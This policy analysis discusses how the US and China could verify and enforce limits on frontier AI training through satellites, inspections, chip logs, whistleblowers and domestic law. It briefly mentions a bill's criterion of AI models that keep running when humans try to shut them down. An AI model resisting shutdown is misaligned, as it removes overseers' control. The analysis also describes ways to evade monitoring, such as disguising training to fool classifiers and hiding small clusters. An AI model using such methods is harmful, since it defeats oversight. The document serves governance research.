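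A count by country can also mislead, because companies rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that foreign data centres supply about a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models. Monitors therefore need to know who is using a chip as well as where it is. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the American rule of November 2026 already requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users.

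The paper on chip exports proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total compute to the U.S. government twice a year. This might be enough for export controls, but a 100-day training run could start and finish between two reports. A treaty would need at least monthly reports, and providers would have to compare records because a customer can split its work among several of them.

### Finding large data centres

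Satellites can look for undeclared sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, almost all of which turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a building of roughly 2,000 square metres could hold the chips, but would need cooling towers that normally serve much larger buildings. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

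In one study, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. With so few small sites, the boundary is rough, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But smaller sites are physically harder to identify, because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

Monitors could use electricity records to find sites worth investigating, such as those with a 10 MW load, but the records would not prove what is inside. AI data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Only the local utility has the records, so monitors would need the other government's cooperation to get them. They would also need it for surveillance flights, but not for satellite imagery.

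A 29,000-chip cluster would draw about 29 MW, enough to make it easy to detect if nobody tries to hide it. If a government does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be hard to hide. The Institute for Progress therefore wants American intelligence agencies to start locating foreign computing power now, using human sources and supply-chain records as well as satellites.

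### Sending inspectors

Once monitors know about a site, inspectors could visit it to compare the chips' serial numbers with the factory's records and look for chips that don't belong there. They would return at short notice to see whether anything had moved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as deployable today, but it is labour-intensive because each visit shows only what is happening that day, so visits must be repeated. The strictest audits, with destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

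Inspections also reveal more confidential information than other verification methods. A visitor to a frontier data centre could learn how the chips are connected, how the company guards its model weights, and perhaps which government agencies rent space. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states may refuse to open military sites that contain AI chips. Even an honest government would then have trouble proving that it was complying with the limit.

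Evaluators embedded in an American company could establish what it is doing, but METR's findings would reassure the U.S. government more than China's. China would probably want to embed its own evaluators, or an international team it had helped to choose.

If inspectors can't tell what running chips are being used for, they can at least confirm that the chips are off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. But chips that are switched off can't serve customers. The Institute for Progress warns that, without better tools, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing", because governments could verify a shutdown but not a slower pace.

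### Establishing what the chips computed

Developers use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions. An agreement that allows the second and limits the first needs some way to tell them apart without handing a rival the model, the data or the customers' messages. Researchers are working on several methods:

- Meters record a data centre's power use and other physical signals, which differ between kinds of work. If the declared work explains 20 MW of a 29 MW load, inspectors can ask about the other nine.
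- Network taps record the data that passes between chips, and software checks it against what the owner declared.
- Security features inside a chip keep a protected log of what it ran.
- Trusted computers repeat small samples of the declared work and check that the results match.
- An AI inspector examines secret material, reports only whether the owner kept the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

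Inspectors can check a data centre's records by repeating a small random sample of the recorded work. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check k pieces, they catch at least one false piece with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks will find a false piece 95% of the time, however large the data centre is. If 10% are false, 30 checks are enough. The calculation assumes that honest work produces the same result when repeated, which isn't always true of large AI systems, and that the owner's log covers everything the chips did.

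Network records matter because of the second assumption. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to record all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This would help with a serious obstacle, since China and the United States have little reason to trust each other's security chips. The method can't find hidden data centres.

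Training and ordinary use are also becoming harder to distinguish. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does when customers use it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that an owner might disguise forbidden work to fool an automatic classifier. A classifier that performs well when owners don't disguise their work may therefore do much worse against a government that is trying to evade it.

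None of these tools is ready. The Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on them, and says even that figure may be too high. It proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching other teams cheating. A suitable test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, a small sum in this industry. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect the hardware methods to remain beatable until those solutions are developed.

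On 24 November 2026, Chinese, American and other scholars published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how to turn broad safety goals into claims that the other side can check. The paper is not a government position, but a verification method that experts from both countries helped to design would be easier for both governments to accept.

### Protecting whistleblowers

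A forbidden training run on 29,000 chips needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, and would add interviews in which inspectors question staff separately and compare their answers.

A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 500 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is roughly 99%. If only 20 know, the chance is roughly 18%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is a weak assumption because a government can choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once.

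The treaty itself would have to protect whistleblowers. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret data centre to American inspectors would risk prosecution for spying, and an American who reported one to Chinese inspectors would face much the same risk. Both governments could legalise reports that went through a confidential joint office and covered only violations of the agreement, which would also limit what a rival learned. The treaty could let whistleblowers and their families leave the country. A government determined to cheat might still ignore these promises, so the programme would work best for people who can leave before they report.

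### Why lower caps are harder to police

Each tenfold cut in the cap cuts the size of the smallest forbidden cluster tenfold:

| Cap (FLOP) | Chips for a 100-day run | Power | Can satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW | Yes, and hiding it would be very hard |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | Usually, unless somebody hides it well |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Not reliably |
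| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW | No |

The number of innocent sites that look similar also grows as the data centres in question get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If one team of inspectors can visit 50 sites a year, then on the high estimates 27 teams could visit every site above 10 MW annually, while covering every site above 0.1 MW would take 600.

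As algorithms improve, the cap has to fall to keep preventing the same abilities. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. Suppose a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP is just low enough to prevent some dangerous ability. At the slowest rate, that ability takes 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after a year and about 10²⁵ after two. In the first year, the cluster needed for a 100-day run shrinks from 29,000 chips to under 10,000, which is too small for satellites to detect reliably. At the fastest rate, it shrinks to that size in about three months.

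The governments could keep the cap at its current level and accept that models below it will grow more dangerous, or keep lowering it and monitor ever smaller sites. They could also restrict research that makes training more efficient, but those limits are harder to verify than limits on chips. Inspectors would have to interview researchers and review how companies train their permitted models. Barnett notes that few people can advance frontier AI, so a secret programme might struggle to recruit them unnoticed. The programme would not need them if AI systems could do the research themselves.

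Methods for training one model across many small sites would weaken a cap further. Governments could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored chips, but this would make verification more intrusive.

Uncertainty about how fast algorithms will improve matters more than the exact starting cap. A compute cap might be worth policing for several years if they improve at the slowest rate. At the fastest rate, hidden clusters could be too small to find before the two countries finish negotiating inspections.

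### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most complete design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. The cap is a thousandth of the compute used to train today's frontier models. It would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running existing models.

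Satellites cannot police such a low cap, so the draft would require anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would stay at the monitored sites until better technology allowed them to leave.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate monitoring. They could admit other powerful states later. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and each government could gather its own evidence instead of relying on the technical body. Members would first use export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions against countries that stayed outside the agreement or broke its rules. If those failed, members could take direct action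 to disrupt a dangerous project.

The draft also bans research that would make AI generally more capable or help people evade monitoring. Scher and colleagues call this ban a bad idea in normal circumstances, but think a cap would fail without it. They think the stop could last for decades, and admit that it would mean giving up the American lead and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors.

Under the draft, a country could suddenly withdraw and use the surviving chips for training. If it expelled the inspectors and could use a million H100s for one run, it would finish 10²⁶ FLOP in three days and 10²⁷ in a month. By comparison, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep that country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Destroying the chips would give more warning, but would also end the use of AI that the draft tries to protect. Scher and colleagues chose to keep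 the chips and rely on strong enforcement, betting that the other members could act within weeks.

Their strict cap makes more sense if superintelligence would probably kill everyone, as they believe. For someone who wants only an extra year or two, it requires a lot of intrusion. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and a third would ban those above 10²⁵. The 10²⁷ caps would be much easier to police today, but would allow models roughly as large as the present frontier.

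### Changing the chips, or only asking for notice

More than two dozen researchers propose changing the hardware to make verification easier. Under their "hardwired pause", described in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Governments would gradually phase out the old chips. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, suggests a pause of about ten years.

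If inference-only chips replaced ordinary ones, inspectors would have less to verify, since these chips can't do much forbidden training whatever their owners intend. But millions of ordinary chips already exist, and monitors would need to find and watch them until they were replaced. Inference-only chips could also speed up research if the approved models were good at it.

Under the AI Futures Project's "Plan A," the United States and China would pause frontier research together for a couple of years while they build safeguards. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale because it depends on world leaders setting aside politics and greed.

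War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a much more modest agreement, in which each country declares every training run above some size and lets the other monitor it, with no cap on training. This would appeal most to governments that doubt a small lead can last, because a government that thinks a short lead could become permanent has good reason to hide its training runs from its rival.

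### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals can restrain each other without inspectors. It calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this arrangement, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper argues that such sabotage is fairly easy and that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

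An arrangement like this involves no signatures and no foreign inspectors in data centres. It also provides a direct way to stop a forbidden project, which many treaties lack.

Threatening to sabotage dangerous projects doesn't remove the need for verification. A government still has to find those projects and distinguish them from harmless ones, using only spies and satellites. A hidden cluster of 29,000 chips is no easier for a saboteur to find than for an inspector. Mistakes are also far more dangerous than they are in inspections, because a government that bombs the wrong building may start a war.

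Accidents would also be dangerous, because if a Chinese data centre failed during a crisis, Beijing might have to decide very quickly whether a fault, a stray AI agent or an American attack had caused it.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes delayed them but led the targeted countries to hide their work. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked around 1,000 Iranian centrifuges by 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

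*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares such a regime to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences so that neither superpower could escape retaliation. The equivalent for AI would be to leave data centres open to attack. But a data centre that a rival government can enter is also easier for thieves to break into, and American developers have spent much of 2026 trying to close such security gaps.

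Sabotage makes more sense as a last resort to back up an inspection agreement, which is roughly its role in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. If governments used it instead of inspection, they would be taking much bigger risks based on worse information.

### Lessons from arms control

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it, then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Moscow blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

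This is a strong argument against an AI limit that depends on trust, and a warning against relying on whistleblowers. By the earlier calculation, a secret shared by thousands should have come out within a year, but people in a closed society who each knew a small part of it kept it for well over a decade.

Large AI projects are, for now, easier to detect than biological weapons programs. A laboratory can grow anthrax in equipment that also makes vaccines, while a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. As algorithms improve, developers will need fewer chips, and a run that used only 300 would be about as hard to find as a biological weapons laboratory.

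Nuclear treaties dealt with uncertainty by specifying what to count. The first U.S.-Soviet limits, in 1972, covered missile launchers but not warheads, because satellites could detect only the launchers. The New START treaty of 2010 counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. These rules were crude, but neither side could argue much about the totals.

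A counting rule for AI could assume that every chip in a data centre is training a model at 40% of its top speed. A site with 100,000 H100s would then count as 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP per 100 days, regardless of what its owner said the chips were doing. Unlike missiles, however, chips also do civilian work, so a rule that treated every chip as a training chip would force companies to switch off machines that serve customers. New software can also make the same chips more dangerous between inspections, which rarely happens with missiles.

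The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 placed inspectors at the gates of one American and one Soviet missile factory, a good precedent for monitors at a chip plant. Verifying what an AI model will do is harder. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) reports that the banned Soviet SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages. Inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement of a model's weights and code shows what the model will do. This is a serious problem for an agreement about how AI behaves, but a less serious one for a cap on compute, because chips and electricity are physical.

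No method will give certainty, so the two governments would have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In 1963, according to War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. If, hypothetically, one of 30 suspicious tremors was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 23% chance. The negotiators settled for a treaty that left out underground tests. An AI agreement might similarly begin by covering only the largest training runs.

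How much doubt about compliance the two countries can tolerate depends on how they see the danger. If both fear disaster enough to be in the stag hunt described earlier, fairly weak verification could reassure them. If they think the risk is small enough to put them in a prisoner's dilemma, verification has to be good enough to deter cheating.

Nuclear inspectors have also missed undeclared work. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites without discovering the secret programme next to them. In 1997 it adopted rules that let inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. An AI treaty should let inspectors visit undeclared places from the start. Environmental sampling has no equivalent for AI, because a finished training run leaves only files, whereas enriching uranium leaves particles that a cotton swab can pick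 up months later.

The most important difference between an AI model and a nuclear weapon is that the model's files are easy to copy. Barnett notes that the weights of the best downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train may run on a few. Inspectors who find an illegal bomb can watch its owner dismantle it, but if they find an illegal model, it is probably too late to contain it, because copies may remain even after its owner deletes it.

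Governments would therefore need to agree in advance on how to respond to a suspected violation, and then respond quickly. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the dispute went on for five years before the United States withdrew. Even a dispute a tenth as long, about six months, would outlast a 100-day training run.

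## Mandatory domestic limits, and how the options depend on one another

A treaty binds governments, so Washington and Beijing would each have to make their own developers obey it. A government that can do this can also order a slowdown without a treaty. A U.S. order would cover Meta and xAI whether or not they wanted to slow down, and the companies would not have to reach an agreement with each other.

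### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay outlines a law of this kind. It would apply only to frontier companies, and Diario TI describes its five parts:

1. Companies would assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers would look for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
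3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would have to observe a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build later ones.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds, and could stop a company from training or deploying a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety.

The first three would mostly keep the government informed, though a failed test could stop a model. The last two would slow development by design. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet estimate how much delay the fifth would cause.

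In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block a model's deployment. By November, he also wanted regulators to be able to stop training and internal use. This addition is important because OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The June essay compares AI regulation to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. The comparison fits the second principle better than the fifth, since the agency decides whether aircraft are safe to fly but not how quickly manufacturers may improve them.

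### What existing law can delay

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, which Amodei describes as transparency legislation. California's has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on a new model's risks before releasing it. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law can therefore delay a model if the developer's own framework requires a delay, but the developer can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

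New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that ban out of the law. The law now relies on disclosure as well, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict or withdraw such a model, and to fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market. A developer could release a model in the United States first, or keep it in California for research. The Commission can delay a model's arrival in Europe, and that threat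 might make developers more careful everywhere, but the Commission has no clear power to stop an American training run.

The U.S. government needed no new law to shut off a frontier model in June 2026, when it used export controls against two Claude models. But export controls determine who may receive a technology, so they are a poor way to regulate how fast a company develops it at home.

### The federal bills

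Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes several federal proposals that could stop a model:

| Proposal | How it could stop a model | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, deployment or internal use in an emergency | In the House, under revision |
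| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development would pause until a federal agency exists to protect the public | In both chambers |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Models capable of recursive self-improvement would be illegal until safeguards are in place | Planned |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Planned |

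The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. Its emergency power requires a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", whereas Amodei's checkpoint would hold back a model that had outgrown its safeguards even if nobody expected a disaster soon. Trahan has been rewriting the bill. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits. These requirements would show how much of the research AI is doing but would not limit it. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

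Fines alone would not enforce a limit. The June draft set them at up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A developer that broke one rule for six months would owe at most about $183 million, or 0.015% of the valuation at which OpenAI was seeking money in November. A company that expected to gain several months on its rivals would pay that. The power to stop a training run is therefore much more useful than the fine.

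The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest, but its reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. Its criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the model down. Today's models arguably meet the first two. The ban would cover much of the present frontier if a model had to meet only one criterion, but it might cover nothing yet if a model had to meet all of them.

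Like the safe-harbour bills, those already introduced will lapse in early January, and their sponsors will have to start again.

### Whether states could go further

Most leading American developers are based in California, so the state could impose a waiting period on them by itself. Congress could prevent this through preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law.

Attempts to preempt state AI laws have mostly failed. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to sue states over AI laws it considered too burdensome, but only Congress can preempt a state law (Roll Call, *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard*, 2026). The June draft would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from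 Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it would grow 512-fold during the freeze.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July was narrower and would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state waiting period arguably falls outside all three areas, so it might have survived. Trahan's November outline would preserve any state law that protects people more than the federal law does. Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

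Industry groups prefer a single national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and it compares one national set of rules with many state ones, so it doesn't measure what a national limit on the pace of AI development would cost.

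### The President and Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Breaking a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so an ordinary bill would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and resisted anything that could hold the industry back, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). His administration has opposed even mild rules, such as Fiefia's Utah bill, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents without slowing anyone down. In February the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable,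 according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the administration also opposed any new federal body with broad power to make rules for AI (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026).

There is some room for agreement. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who has led the push for preemption, hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Trump has signed the White House Accord, which endorses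 outside auditors, so he could accept a law on audits without reversing himself. A legal speed limit would be much harder to reconcile with his statements. A law that allows but does not require officials to stop a model might have no effect during his term, since his own Commerce Secretary would decide whether to use it.

### Who writes the rules, and who applies them

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, thinks rules for frontier developers would let the largest firms write the law and shut out everyone else, because only the largest can afford the lawyers. He also calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, saying that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Both objections appear in Freedom Bunker.

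Anthropic's lobbying lends some support to the charge about incumbents. Diario TI notes that a draft law from Anthropic that became public in October would override state laws, the opposite of what Amodei recommends in his essay. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says the company lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever is in the essays. Anthropic may have changed its mind between October and November, but its position on the next bill will be better evidence of its views than the draft law or the essay.

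The five principles would affect newcomers in different ways. Small companies would be exempt. Once a company grew large enough for the law to apply, it would have to pay for audits and wait for officials to approve its models, which established companies could handle more easily. A capability threshold would help newcomers, because it would hold back the leaders while companies behind them could keep advancing until they reached it. A firm that wanted to protect its position would therefore ask for audits and approvals without a threshold.

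Regulators will make mistakes. Amodei conceded in June that they often lack the information they need, and that people may not understand a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them. He would limit the government's blocking power to four kinds of risk and add protections against political favouritism. Mowshowitz worries more that the rules will be too weak. He doesn't know how to write a risk-report requirement that Meta or xAI would find hard to game, and he doubts that compulsory tests would constrain developers.

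At present, the company that hopes to sell a model decides whether it is safe enough. Even a mediocre regulator would catch some of the company's errors. If each missed 20% of dangerous models, and their mistakes were independent, only 4% would get past both. In practice they would share many tests and blind spots, so the improvement would be smaller. The regulator would also create a new problem by mistakenly blocking some safe and useful models. If people distrust the regulator, a fixed waiting period is safer than a capability threshold because it leaves officials less to decide.

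### Why a legal order avoids most antitrust trouble

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, and a company does not make an agreement by obeying a legal limit. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that the city's rent controls amounted to price fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the city had imposed the limits by itself and the landlords had only obeyed them. Similarly, if Congress ordered a 90-day waiting period, Anthropic and OpenAI could both comply without conspiring, and subscribers who disliked the slower pace would have no antitrust case against them for complying.

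Companies could still face antitrust liability for agreeing to do more than the law required, for example by all waiting 180 days. A law that let the companies set the limit might not protect them either. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), state law required wine producers to set resale prices and merchants to follow them. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down because the state neither set the prices nor reviewed them. That case concerned a state law, and Congress can grant an exemption, but the ruling is still a reason for drafters to have officials set the limit.

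OpenAI's approach lacks this protection. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a plan to limit superintelligence through standards that companies agree on among themselves. The plan assigns no particular role to the government, according to Diario TI. If the standards limited the pace of development, the companies would need the kind of exemption that many antitrust experts oppose.

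### Does one company's restraint lead to a joint slowdown?

One company's restraint can persuade its rivals to follow in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, and the evidence doesn't yet show which game AI developers are playing. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. By early December, no rival had announced a delay to match Anthropic's, though only a few days had passed. Anthropic had earlier suggested a joint pause, and Scientific American quotes the objection that "Elon Musk would never slow down."

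If one company's restraint leads to a joint slowdown, it will probably do so by making a law easier to write. Developers had been publishing voluntary safety frameworks for two years when California made them compulsory in 2025. Lawmakers could similarly learn from Anthropic's 14-day wait which safety work needs an exception and how often a model triggers the wait. Amodei says he hopes to formalise the company's steps over time.

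Voluntary steps can also delay a law, because opponents can point to them as proof that companies don't need one. Opponents could use the White House Accord this way. Amodei rejects that argument, even for his own company, and writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. One careless developer could endanger everybody even if all the others showed restraint.

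### Does slowing at home require a deal with China?

The United States can start a domestic slowdown without China, but without an agreement the slowdown can't last much longer than the American lead. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* quotes Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He thinks this is enough time to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees.

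Both men would also lengthen the lead by tightening export controls. In early December, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them, according to Lau and colleagues. A permanent ban would leave Washington with less to offer in a later deal.

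If the United States slows down first, that could help or hurt the negotiations. If Beijing doubts that the United States would ever hold back, an American law that everybody can read would be more convincing than a president's promise. But if American developers have already stopped, China can benefit without giving anything in return. Congress could reduce this problem by making the limit expire after six months unless China adopted a similar one.

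### Can a treaty work without domestic powers?

A government can't guarantee a limit that it has no power to impose on its own companies. If Trump promised Xi that no American developer would exceed a cap, and xAI exceeded it, Trump would need legal authority to stop the training run. He would also need authority to admit inspectors to private data centres and make companies hand over records.

In the case of the Chemical Weapons Convention, that authority came late, which delayed inspections. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law applying it to private industry until October 1998. International inspectors first visited American commercial chemical plants in 2000. A three-year delay would seriously undermine an AI agreement. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a third of its previous level each year, it would fall by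 a factor of 27 before the first inspection.

China's government can pressure its companies more easily, but it would also have to extend its rules. It reviews chatbots before public release, which controls what users see but not what laboratories train.

A law like the one Amodei proposes would create much of what a treaty needs, including testers, incident reports and a legal power to stop training. A treaty therefore almost requires domestic powers like these, but the United States could pass such a law without a treaty.

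### Three versions of a six-month halt

Suppose two American labs are tied for the lead, a third is three months behind, and the best Chinese lab is seven months behind. These gaps fit Amodei's description of the race and Epoch AI's average gap for China. The table gives each lab's position in months of normal progress from today's best model. In the first scenario, the two leaders stop training for six months and everyone else continues. In the others, a U.S. law or a verified U.S.-China cap forbids models more capable than today's best, so labs that are behind can still catch up to it.

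| After six months | Two leaders | Third U.S. lab | Best Chinese lab | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops | +6 | +3 | −1 | None |
| The two leaders stop | 0 | +3 | −1 | 3 months |
| U.S. law | 0 | 0 | −1 | 6 months |
| Verified U.S.-China cap | 0 | 0 | −1 | 6 months |

If only the leaders stop for the planned six months, the third lab passes them after three months and is three months ahead when the pause ends. The company that chose not to slow down then has the most capable model, and the pause has delayed the frontier by only three months. The leaders might also have exposed themselves to antitrust suits by agreeing to stop, a risk the third lab would have avoided.

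A U.S. law prevents that outcome. All three American labs finish level and can spend the full six months on safety work. But China is now one month behind instead of seven. If it had started six months behind, the low end of Amodei's range, it would have caught up, and if it had started 12 months behind, the United States would still lead by six months.

After six months, the verified cap gives the same result as the U.S. law, because the Chinese lab hasn't reached the limit yet. The results differ if the arrangements continue for a year. Under the law, the Chinese lab reaches +5 and leads the world, and the frontier has lost seven months in total. Under the cap, the Chinese lab stops at zero like every other lab, and the frontier has lost 12 months. A deal that froze each lab where it started would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would be unlikely to sign it.

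The seven-month figure is based on Chinese labs keeping up their normal pace. If export controls or a lack of new American models to copy slowed them down, the law could delay the frontier for longer, about a year by the AI Futures Project's estimate.

The cap could also last longer than one might expect under imperfect verification. A secret Chinese project that started seven months behind and advanced at half speed, because it could hide only a few chips, would take 14 months to reach the limit, giving inspectors that long to find it.
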